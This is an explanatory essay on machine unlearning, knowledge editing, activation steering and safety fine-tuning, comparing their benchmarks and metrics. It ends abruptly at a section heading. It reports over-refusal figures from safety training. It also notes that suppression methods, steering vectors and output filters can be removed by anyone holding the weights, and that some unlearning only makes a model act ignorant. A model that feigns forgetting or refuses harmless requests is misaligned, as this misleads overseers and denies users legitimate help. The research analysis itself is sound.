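# Why neighbouring machine learning fields do not test their methods against each other

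## Four ways to change a language model and the fields that study them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. When a user types a prompt, the network computes further numbers from the weights and the prompt, layer by layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes that text. Training a large model costs so much that developers rarely repeat it to fix a single fault, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to change an existing model.

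Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Knowledge editing changes a model's answers to chosen questions and leaves its other answers unchanged. Activation steering alters a model's activations while it runs. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Each has its own research literature and tests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques for modifying a trained model and describes a literature so fragmented that methods are difficult to compare.

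### A request about one date of birth

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) reported that the complainant was the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. OpenAI refused to do either, arguing that it could not correct the data. It could block output on prompts containing his name, but this would also block everything else about him.

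In a simplified version of that request, a woman wants a model to stop answering the question "When was she born?" with a certain date. All four kinds of method offer some way to do this, but they differ in what they would change in the model and what they would leave behind.

### Machine unlearning

Unlearning began with data protection law. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) addressed the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR and in similar Californian and Canadian legislation. The obvious way to honour a deletion request is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's data, but this takes a lot of time and computing. The paper proposed dividing the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only on the shard that held the deleted record.

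Retraining also supplies the definition of success. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence the developer wants to remove. What remains is the retain set, $R = D \setminus F$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the strict goal as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone. Training involves chance, so each procedure produces a distribution of possible models, written $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\tau$ is the largest distance that still counts as success. The measure can compare the models' weights or their behaviour on a set of prompts. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. *System-Aware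 Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that, even for some model classes as simple as linear classifiers, exact unlearning requires storing the whole dataset.

For the date of birth, $F$ would contain every training document that gives the date. The retrained reference might guess another date or answer "I don't know", and the unlearned model should do the same rather than give no answer. If the date also appears in documents that remain in $R$, both models may still state it.

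Schrems's case is even harder because his date was wrong. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, describe such false statements as newly generated content rather than copies of incorrect training data. If no document contained the false date, there is nothing to put in the forget set, and strict unlearning offers him no remedy. Lawyers have not settled whether every such false statement counts as personal data.

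Many papers on language models use "unlearning" more loosely, for any method that makes a model stop showing some knowledge. Yoon and colleagues reject this usage. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods for removing particular examples, developed mainly for privacy, from methods for removing a behaviour, which matter more in safety work. A common test of unlearning in the looser sense compares the model's reply with the original answer. ROUGE, for instance, measures how many words the two share, and a low score counts as forgetting.

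### Knowledge editing

The problem behind knowledge editing was error. A model learns some facts wrongly, and others go out of date when a country changes its head of state. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, worked with a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. They wanted it to answer "Windhoek", to give the same answer when someone phrased the question differently, and to keep its answers to unrelated questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, put the aim in one formula:

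$$f_{\Theta^*}(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in X_e \\ f_{\Theta_0}(x) & \text{if } x \notin X_e \end{cases}$$

$f_{\Theta_0}$ is the original model, $f_{\Theta^*}$ is the edited model, and $X_e$ is the scope of the edit, the set of questions whose answer should change. The edited model gives the new answer $y^*$ to questions in $X_e$ and answers all others as the original model did.

Most editing methods work by changing the model's weights. De Cao and colleagues trained a second network to predict the weight change that would install a given fact. While training this network, they limited how much the language model's predictions on other inputs could change. A later method, ROME, treats part of the language model as a store of keys and values and writes one association into it with a small, direct change to a weight matrix.

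De Cao and colleagues also proposed four measurements. Success rate is how often the edited model gives the revised answer, and equivalence accuracy is how often it does so on paraphrased inputs. Retain accuracy is how often it keeps its original answers on other inputs. The fourth measures how much performance the model loses on the wider task. Editing papers now usually call the first three properties reliability, generalisation and locality, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Locality is close to what researchers in other fields call utility, which is how well the changed model still does everything it was not meant to lose.

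An editor needs a replacement answer. If the woman wants the wrong date of birth corrected, editing suits the request, with the correct date as $y^*$. If she wants the model to give no date at all, someone must choose what it should say instead. A new date of birth should also change the model's answers to related questions, such as how old she is and perhaps whether she is younger than her brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits and found that prominent editing methods failed to make these related changes consistently.

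### Activation steering

Steering came out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. As Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, recount, researchers first altered activations as an experiment, to find out what the internal parts of a model did. Work on steering leans on the idea that a model represents many concepts, at least approximately, as directions in the space of its activations. Pushing the activations along such a direction should then strengthen the concept in the output. In the notation of Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a steered layer computes

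$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b + m v$$

where $h_i$ is the activation entering the layer, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's ordinary weights, $v$ is the steering vector and $m$ is the steering strength.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer for each, and used the difference as $v$. When they added a multiple of $v$ to the activations for "I hate you because", the continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. The method needs no training and can work with as few as two prompts. It doesn't change the weights, so removing the vector restores the original model.

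Success here depends on both how strong the intended effect is and how good the text otherwise remains. Turner and colleagues lowered the toxicity score of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112 on prompts likely to provoke toxic language. But its disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and the relevance of its text to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. A model's preference for the target concept grew roughly in proportion to $m$ at low strengths, then levelled off. Its ability to produce coherent, valid answers was highest near $m = 0$ and declined as the push grew.

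A researcher could steer the model away from the date by contrasting prompts on which it gives dates of birth with prompts on which it declines, then adding the resulting vector to the model's activations. The model might stop giving the date. But the vector would probably also make it less willing to give other people's dates of birth, and anyone running their own copy of the model could leave the vector out.

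### Safety fine-tuning

A model trained to be helpful may also help someone who asks how to build a weapon. Developers usually address this with safety fine-tuning. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes three components. Meta's team first trained the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe responses. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on human judgements, scores the outputs for safety. Finally, they had the model answer prompts under an instruction to be safe and trained it to give the same answers without that instruction.

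The simplest form of the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in H} \log P_\theta(r_x \mid x) \; - \sum_{x \in B} \log P_\theta(a_x \mid x)$$

$H$ is a set of harmful prompts, each with a written refusal $r_x$, and $B$ is a set of ordinary prompts, each with a helpful answer $a_x$. The loss falls as the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns more probability to refusals in $H$ and to helpful answers in $B$. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this mixture and adds harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Preference-based training instead makes the refusal more probable relative to a compliant answer to the same harmful prompt.

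Researchers mostly use two measurements, the share of harmful prompts that still get a harmful answer (the attack success rate) and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which measures excess caution. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calculates both by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Lowering one rate can sharply raise the other. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an eight-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts alone cut attack success on one benchmark from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Refusal is also no longer the only target of training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give.

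A developer could add the question about the woman's birth to $H$, with a polite refusal as its target. Training on this example would change the weights, but the date might well remain recoverable. Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that training on demonstrations or preferences mostly suppresses a capability rather than removing it. They add that unlearning, which is meant to remove a capability, can also leave traces of it.

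### How the fields would score the same reply

Suppose the retrained reference model, which was trained on no document containing the date, outputs a guess. Suppose also that the editor's target is the correct date, the steering vector is meant to make the model withhold dates of birth, and the safety test checks for refusal phrases. The four methods' tests then give different verdicts on four possible replies.

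| Reply to "When was she born?" | Strict unlearning: behaves like the retrained reference | Loose unlearning: shares no words with the old answer | Editing: gives the new answer | Steering: withholds the date in fluent, relevant text | Safety fine-tuning: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I cannot share that." | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The correct date | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
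| An invented date | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A sentence about her career, with no date | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first column is a simplification, because strict unlearning concerns the whole range of a model's behaviour and no single reply can show whether it has been achieved. The contrast with the second column still holds. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can push word overlap towards zero while moving the model away from the retrained reference. Conversely, an invented date may be exactly what strict unlearning requires, but it is a new false statement about the woman.

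Each field also checks whether a change harms the model's other behaviour, which matters as much as whether it corrects the targeted reply. The name filter that OpenAI described in the Schrems case would have stopped the model from giving the wrong date, but it would have failed any test of locality or utility that included another question about Schrems.

### Benchmarks, baselines and the missing comparison

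Researchers make such tests repeatable with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that anyone can use to test a method. A metric is the number the scoring produces, such as attack success rate or retain accuracy. A baseline is a method that researchers compare a new one against. A weak baseline is outdated, badly tuned or given fewer resources than the new method, so beating it proves little.

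The choice of baseline can change the conclusion of an experiment. On the ripple-effects benchmark, the highest scores came from a simple baseline that supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Comparing only the specialised editing methods would have ranked them without showing that this baseline outperformed them all.

On paper the methods look close enough to compare. Xu and colleagues write fine-tuning and steering as versions of one equation:

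$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\, h_i + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning a layer changes $W$, and often $b$ too. Steering keeps $\Delta W$ at zero and changes only $b$, by the same amount for every input. The fields also work on some of the same practical problems. The survey *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) defines knowledge editing to include removing private information. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists steering methods built for knowledge editing and others built for safe responses.

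Xu and colleagues observe that researchers often study these methods in isolation, with different assumptions and evaluation protocols. Ostermann and colleagues report that steering papers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and only to a limited extent with fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues deliberately left out fine-tuning, explaining in a footnote that they wanted to consider lighter interventions. Li and colleagues found that most technical papers on unlearning did not include editing methods as baselines.

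Some of this separation may be justified. A person with a legal right to deletion needs a different guarantee than a company that wants its chatbot to decline a question, and a single ranking of methods could hide that difference. But all four fields could address a request about one date of birth. Why do researchers so seldom test the methods against each other when their problems overlap like this?

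## What unlearning benchmarks measure

Even within machine unlearning, researchers use one name for their goal but score it in ways that can rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders. Of four widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE compare the changed model with a retrained reference, while RWKU and WMDP measure how often the model still gives the right answer and score any drop as progress.

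### What each benchmark requires a model to forget

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts, so that it is clear exactly where a model learned what it has to forget. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the team fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and keep the rest. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining authors only, which takes little compute because the fine-tuning is short. A separate score, model utility, covers the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which falls close to zero if any one of them does.

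Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE* from real texts that their starting models had not seen: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one model on all the texts and another on the retain set alone. Three of their six criteria matter to the owner of the data. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. The other three matter to the company running the model, which wants to preserve utility, remove large amounts of text and handle one request after another.

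To check whether a model reveals its training data, MUSE uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's confidence whether it trained on a given text. The attack's success is a number called AUC. It stays near 0.5 when the attacker can only guess, and moves away from 0.5 in either direction when the model gives something away. MUSE reports

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

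and the best value is zero. A method can miss it on both sides. If the model still finds the deleted text familiar, the attacker knows it was in the training data. But if the model finds the text far less likely than other unseen text of the same kind, that also singles it out.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RWKU* that nobody handling a real request would have such a tidy forget set. A model may have learned about a famous person from thousands of documents, and most developers do not publish their training data. RWKU therefore supplies only the names of 200 famous people and the original model. It tests forgetting with 13,131 questions, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the answer. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to answer who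 wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who played Jack Torrance in the film. The score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the reply repeats in the same order. Lower scores on the forgetting questions are better, and there is no retrained model for comparison.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, which cost over $200,000 to produce. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 3,668 questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25%. The benchmark supplies biology papers and code documents as training material for unlearning, but nobody retrains a model without them. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on the WMDP questions while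 barely lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

Li, Pan and colleagues also proposed CUT, an unlearning method that borrows from activation steering. They recorded a model's activations on prompts that called it a novice at a dangerous topic and on prompts that called it an expert, took the difference, and fine-tuned the weights so that hazardous text pushed the activations towards the novice side. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Nearby subjects suffered more, with sharp drops in knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

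| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main evidence of forgetting | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Statistical match with the reference | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Low word overlap; membership attack no more successful than on the reference | Yes, but only the membership score aims to match it |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Low word overlap | No |
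| WMDP | Hazardous scientific and technical knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy near 25% | No |

Whether a benchmark has a reference depends largely on the cost of retraining. TOFU and MUSE have one because their designers added the knowledge by fine-tuning and need to repeat only that step. RWKU and WMDP test knowledge that models picked up in their original training, which almost nobody can afford to repeat. However, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that models tend to lose recently learned facts during any further training, so some of the forgetting on TOFU and MUSE may owe little to the unlearning method.

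### How TOFU calculates forget quality

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the most direct attempt among the four to test the strict definition of unlearning. It starts with a single question. One of Maini and colleagues' examples asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of that answer, $c$, and five wrong answers, $w_1$ to $w_5$, such as one naming romance. The truth ratio compares how probable the model finds them:

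$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $|c|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. The exponent adjusts for length, because longer answers would otherwise look less probable. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the original answer unusually probable, regardless of what else the model remembers.

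Suppose the model gives the correct paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers an average of 0.15. Then $R = 0.25$, and the model clearly favours the correct answer. A model that had not been trained on anything about Montenegro might give 0.30 and 0.27, so $R = 0.9$. Its $R$ would not necessarily be exactly 1, because some wrong answers sound more natural than others, so TOFU sets no target value and compares $R$ with that of the retrained reference model.

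The next step is to calculate $R$ for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. For 20 authors this gives 400 ratios per model. Let $F_U(r)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $r$, and $F_R(r)$ the same share for the reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_U(r) - F_R(r) \right|$$

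The test then converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is called the forget quality. Maini and colleagues count unlearning as failed when it is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, because the test then distinguishes the two models. When they compared a model trained on all the authors with the reference model, the p-value on the forget set was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

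Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with fewer questions detects fewer differences. By the usual approximation, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes with the 40 questions about two authors, compared with about 0.10 with 400 questions. The test does not cover the text the model generates, and it compares the two collections of ratios only as wholes, so a model could pass while differing from the reference on many individual questions.

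Even so, the first methods did badly. Maini and colleagues tried four, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set's answers less probable, and a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know". None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author task, even after ten passes through the forget set. On larger forget sets, some models achieved high forget quality but lost so much utility that they were useless, and some produced gibberish. Later methods have done better, at least on this measure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task later in 2024.

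### Why refusing to answer can look like forgetting

Word overlap is much simpler to calculate than forget quality, but it can rank models wrongly. The full correct answer about Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If the retrained reference incorrectly outputs the same sentence ending in "Romance", eight of the ten words match, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0.8. A model that still encodes the answer but replies "Sorry, I cannot share that" scores 0. If lower is better, the model that refuses ranks well above the reference.

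The same thing happens in real results. Before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 had ROUGE scores of 0.36 and 0.44 on the TOFU questions. The answers could not have been in their training data, but the models produced plausible sentences that shared words with the correct answers. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), several older methods scored well below the retrained model on word overlap because their replies were mostly nonsense.

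MUSE has a retrained model available but uses its scores mainly as upper limits. On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing text and 33.1 for answering questions, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent scored 0 on both, which Lee and colleagues counted as complete success on those two criteria. Its utility score was also 0, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Despite this, it came closest of the eight methods to the retrained model on the membership test, with a PrivLeak of 5.2%.

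RWKU shows that training a model to refuse can have a narrow effect. Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to say that it did not know the answer to questions about each person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned not to answer questions, but it still produced most of the knowledge when the format changed. The best average forgetting score came from a prompt instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, which lowered the score from 79.6 to 12.8 without changing any weights. The instruction also cut the score on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 55.7, and it worked far less well on the smaller Phi-3 model.

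Researchers can also use a benchmark without its reference, the retrained model. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers used TOFU's questions but judged forgetting only by whether the model still produced the original answers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, but its appendix describes the benchmark as a test of erasing some knowledge, preserving other knowledge and resisting extraction, and does not mention the retrained model. Two papers can therefore both report results on TOFU while measuring different things.

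### OpenUnlearning and the attempt at a common test

Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's creators, tried to reduce this fragmentation with shared software. OpenUnlearning brings together nine unlearning algorithms, 16 evaluations and three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP), and was released with more than 450 trained models. They report that, before this, nobody had implemented the method UNDIAL on any of the three benchmarks. RMU, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, had been implemented only for WMDP. NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, had one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE. TOFU also lacked the membership attacks in MUSE.

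Before comparing methods, Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in different forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A faithful metric should score the first group higher. The team measured this with AUC again, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it.

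A version of the truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given before it can complete the rest, scored 0.92. Plain ROUGE scored 0.79, so it would put roughly one pair in five in the wrong order.

The team then checked whether each metric's results held after changes to the model. They compressed about 400 unlearned models to lower numerical precision, which adds no knowledge, and separately retrained them briefly on the forgotten facts. If a model recovers those facts much faster than the retrained reference learns them, an earlier finding that it had forgotten them was probably wrong. Extraction strength scored best overall when these tests were included. Three of the four membership attacks had distinguished the two groups of models very well (0.92 or 0.93), but their results often changed after compression. This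 weakens MUSE's privacy score, which relies on such an attack.

Dorna and colleagues next ranked eight methods on TOFU, allowing each 27 tuning attempts. Their published overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores: memorisation, privacy and utility. The memorisation score is higher when the model shows less of the forgotten knowledge. The privacy score uses membership attacks to measure how closely the model behaves like the retrained reference. The utility score covers the model's remaining abilities and the fluency of its replies. The last column below leaves out privacy, as a benchmark without a retrained reference would have to, and takes the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

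| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Published overall score | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
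| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When the privacy score is left out of the ranking, GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, moves from last place to first. SimNPO, which is first in the published ranking, falls to sixth, and the retrained reference would finish behind six of the eight methods. IdkDPO, which teaches a model to refuse by preferring "I don't know" to the true answer, beats the reference on memorisation by 0.56 to 0.31 but scores 0.06 on privacy, where the reference scores 1.00.

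Dorna and colleagues report that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings, and they leave the choice of the right one to later work. Privacy scores need a retrained reference model and extra unseen data, which a real developer would rarely have, so they tuned each method using only its memorisation and utility scores. This may have favoured settings that make a model forget too aggressively and then score badly on privacy. They also accept that the benchmarks they unified may measure progress poorly, as other researchers had already argued.

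### Whether only one goal should keep the name

Yoon and colleagues argue in a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, that better software cannot fix a disagreement about the goal. They want the term "machine unlearning" to be used only in its strict sense. By that standard, TOFU nearly qualifies, and MUSE qualifies in its privacy test but not in its use of word overlap. They do not count what RWKU and WMDP measure as unlearning, because RWKU measures how robustly a model suppresses knowledge and WMDP measures whether it has lost a capability.

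Part of Yoon and colleagues' argument is about who decides what should be forgotten. When the request is to delete a fixed list of documents, retraining without them shows what the result should be. A request to forget Stephen King has no such reference point, because someone must decide whether it covers his biography, his novels or the films based on them. RWKU counts who wrote *The Shining* as knowledge to forget and who played its lead as knowledge to keep, which is one reasonable choice among several. Yoon and colleagues regard such choices as policy. They think methods for carrying them out should be called something like suppression, editing or alignment, and compared with baselines suited to those goals.

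In their best example, a company trains a model on another developer's step-by-step mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The company later has to unlearn the solutions. If the model refuses every question in that dataset, its word overlap with the solutions falls to zero and it passes a benchmark like RWKU. Yet the company keeps an improvement it was not entitled to, whereas a model retrained without the solutions would lack whatever part of the skill came from them. To detect this difference, a test needs new problems as well as a retrained model for comparison.

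They therefore ask any paper claiming unlearning to name its reference model, explain how it was made and report how far the unlearned model is from it. Where retraining takes too much compute, they accept a substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, as long as the paper states what the substitute can't show. A reference also helps interpret tests of hidden knowledge, because recovering something from a model does not by itself prove that the model retained it from training. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier without any pictures of one class, and a simple probe of its internal features could still pick out that class 77% of the time.

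Many practitioners would reply that they never needed a retrained model. A company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to make a pathogen cares whether users can get the explanation. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it, call both "unlearning", and argue that suppression can deserve priority in commercial products if it meets the practical requirement. They think data protection law may require more. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is useful and often enough, but they object to papers that cite a legal right to deletion as motivation and then offer a low ROUGE score as evidence of success.

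Sorting methods by intention is harder than either group suggests. Ren and colleagues place gradient ascent among the methods meant to remove knowledge, while Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression. Ren and colleagues also review evidence that gradient ascent mostly teaches a model to recognise the forbidden topic and act ignorant. It is often unclear what a method does inside the model, even though the paper's goal is usually clear.

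Comparing a model with a retrained reference does not always distinguish removal from suppression either. The method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* has near-perfect forget quality on TOFU. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs*, it trains an assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's predictions from the original model's as it generates text. The original weights stay the same, so anyone who has them can leave out the subtraction. Yoon and colleagues class this technique as an external filter, but their definition of unlearning allows researchers to compare models by behaviour alone, and the filter passes TOFU's behavioural test. A paper would have to state whether its guarantee covers the weights or only the output, because even the strict sense of "unlearning" does not specify which.

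The broad name is also arguably worth keeping because it puts rival methods in the same experiment. In RWKU, for example, Jin and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO with a prompt instruction, a steering vector and refusal training, and found that the instruction beat all the others at forgetting on Llama 3. A benchmark restricted to strict unlearning would not have needed to include the instruction. Lizzo and Heck's survey likewise covers fine-tuning, added modules, changes to text generation and a knowledge editing system under one heading.

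The broad name has not been enough, however, because the gaps that Dorna and colleagues found were between methods that everyone already called unlearning. Clearer goals could widen the range of comparisons. If a WMDP paper described its aim as suppressing a capability, a reviewer could reasonably ask why it had not tried refusal training or an output filter. As long as the aim is "unlearning", comparing against other unlearning methods seems sufficient. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reports its WMDP experiment in the usual way, with accuracy on hazardous questions, accuracy on MMLU and a comparison with RMU.

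As a compromise, Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier specified what counts as evidence. This seems the most useful version of their proposal, because the damage comes from scores that don't match the stated goal, and changing the vocabulary alone would leave those scores in use. It would also make it easier to say which outside methods belong in a comparison. OpenUnlearning's nine algorithms include refusal training and RMU, which manipulates activations, but no knowledge editor, even though Yoon and colleagues found that some researchers call editing "unlearning".

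## Knowledge editing tested as an unlearning method

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li et al., AAAI 2026) tested five knowledge editing methods against four unlearning methods. Members of the team had helped create WISE, one of the five editing methods, and PISTOL, an unlearning benchmark.

### Making "I don't know" the new answer

A deletion request supplies no replacement answer, so Li and colleagues use a refusal. Let $y$ be the answer to forget and $X_f$ the questions that should no longer produce it. For every question $x$ in $X_f$, they define the two goals as

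$$\text{unlearning: } f(x) \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{editing: } f(x) = \varnothing_x$$

where $\varnothing_x$ is a sentence such as "I don't know". Both goals also require the model to answer all other questions as before. A model that meets the editing goal automatically meets the unlearning goal, but the reverse does not hold, because a wrong answer or a string of gibberish also differs from $y$.

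Li and colleagues do not compare a model with a retrained reference in any of their tests. They argue that a retrained model would also refuse to answer, because developers train chat models to admit ignorance. This is doubtful, since TOFU's starting models made up plausible answers to questions about the invented authors. An edit to "I don't know" therefore fits the loose sense of unlearning better than the strict one.

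### How the five editors work

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit weights that their designers treat as a memory. In each layer, a weight matrix $W$ turns one vector, $k$, into another, $m = Wk$. When the model reads a person's name, $k$ is a key that identifies the person, and $m$ contains the information the layer adds about them. To find the layer to edit, ROME disrupts the model's activations for the name, restores them in one layer at a time, and checks which restorations bring back the correct answer.

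The editor then looks for a new matrix $\tilde W$. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, give a general form of the problem, which in simplified form is

$$\min_{\tilde W}\; \|\tilde W K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\tilde W K_0 - M_0\|^2$$

$K_f$ contains the keys of the facts to change, and $M_n$ contains the outputs that would produce the new answers. $K_0$ and $M_0$ are the keys and outputs for a large sample of other knowledge. The first term is small when the model gives the new answers, and the second is small when everything else stays the same. ROME solves a problem of this kind for one fact at a time. MEMIT edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

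AlphaEdit does more to protect other knowledge. It writes the new matrix as $W + \Delta$ and allows only changes for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so the protected keys $K_0$ produce the same outputs as before. If keys had two components, with $(1, 0)$ protected and $(1, 1)$ the key for the fact to change, AlphaEdit could alter only the column of $W$ that multiplies the second component. The protected key has a zero there, so its output would stay the same, while the other key's output would change by the full amount added to that column.

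GRACE and WISE are built for long series of edits and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE adds a codebook of activations and replacements, and uses a replacement when a new prompt produces an activation close to a stored one. WISE copies part of the model and writes the edits to this copy, called the side memory. For each prompt, it chooses between the original and the copy. With both methods, the old fact remains in the original weights, so anyone with the model's files could remove the addition and recover the fact.

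### Forgetting and retaining, side by side

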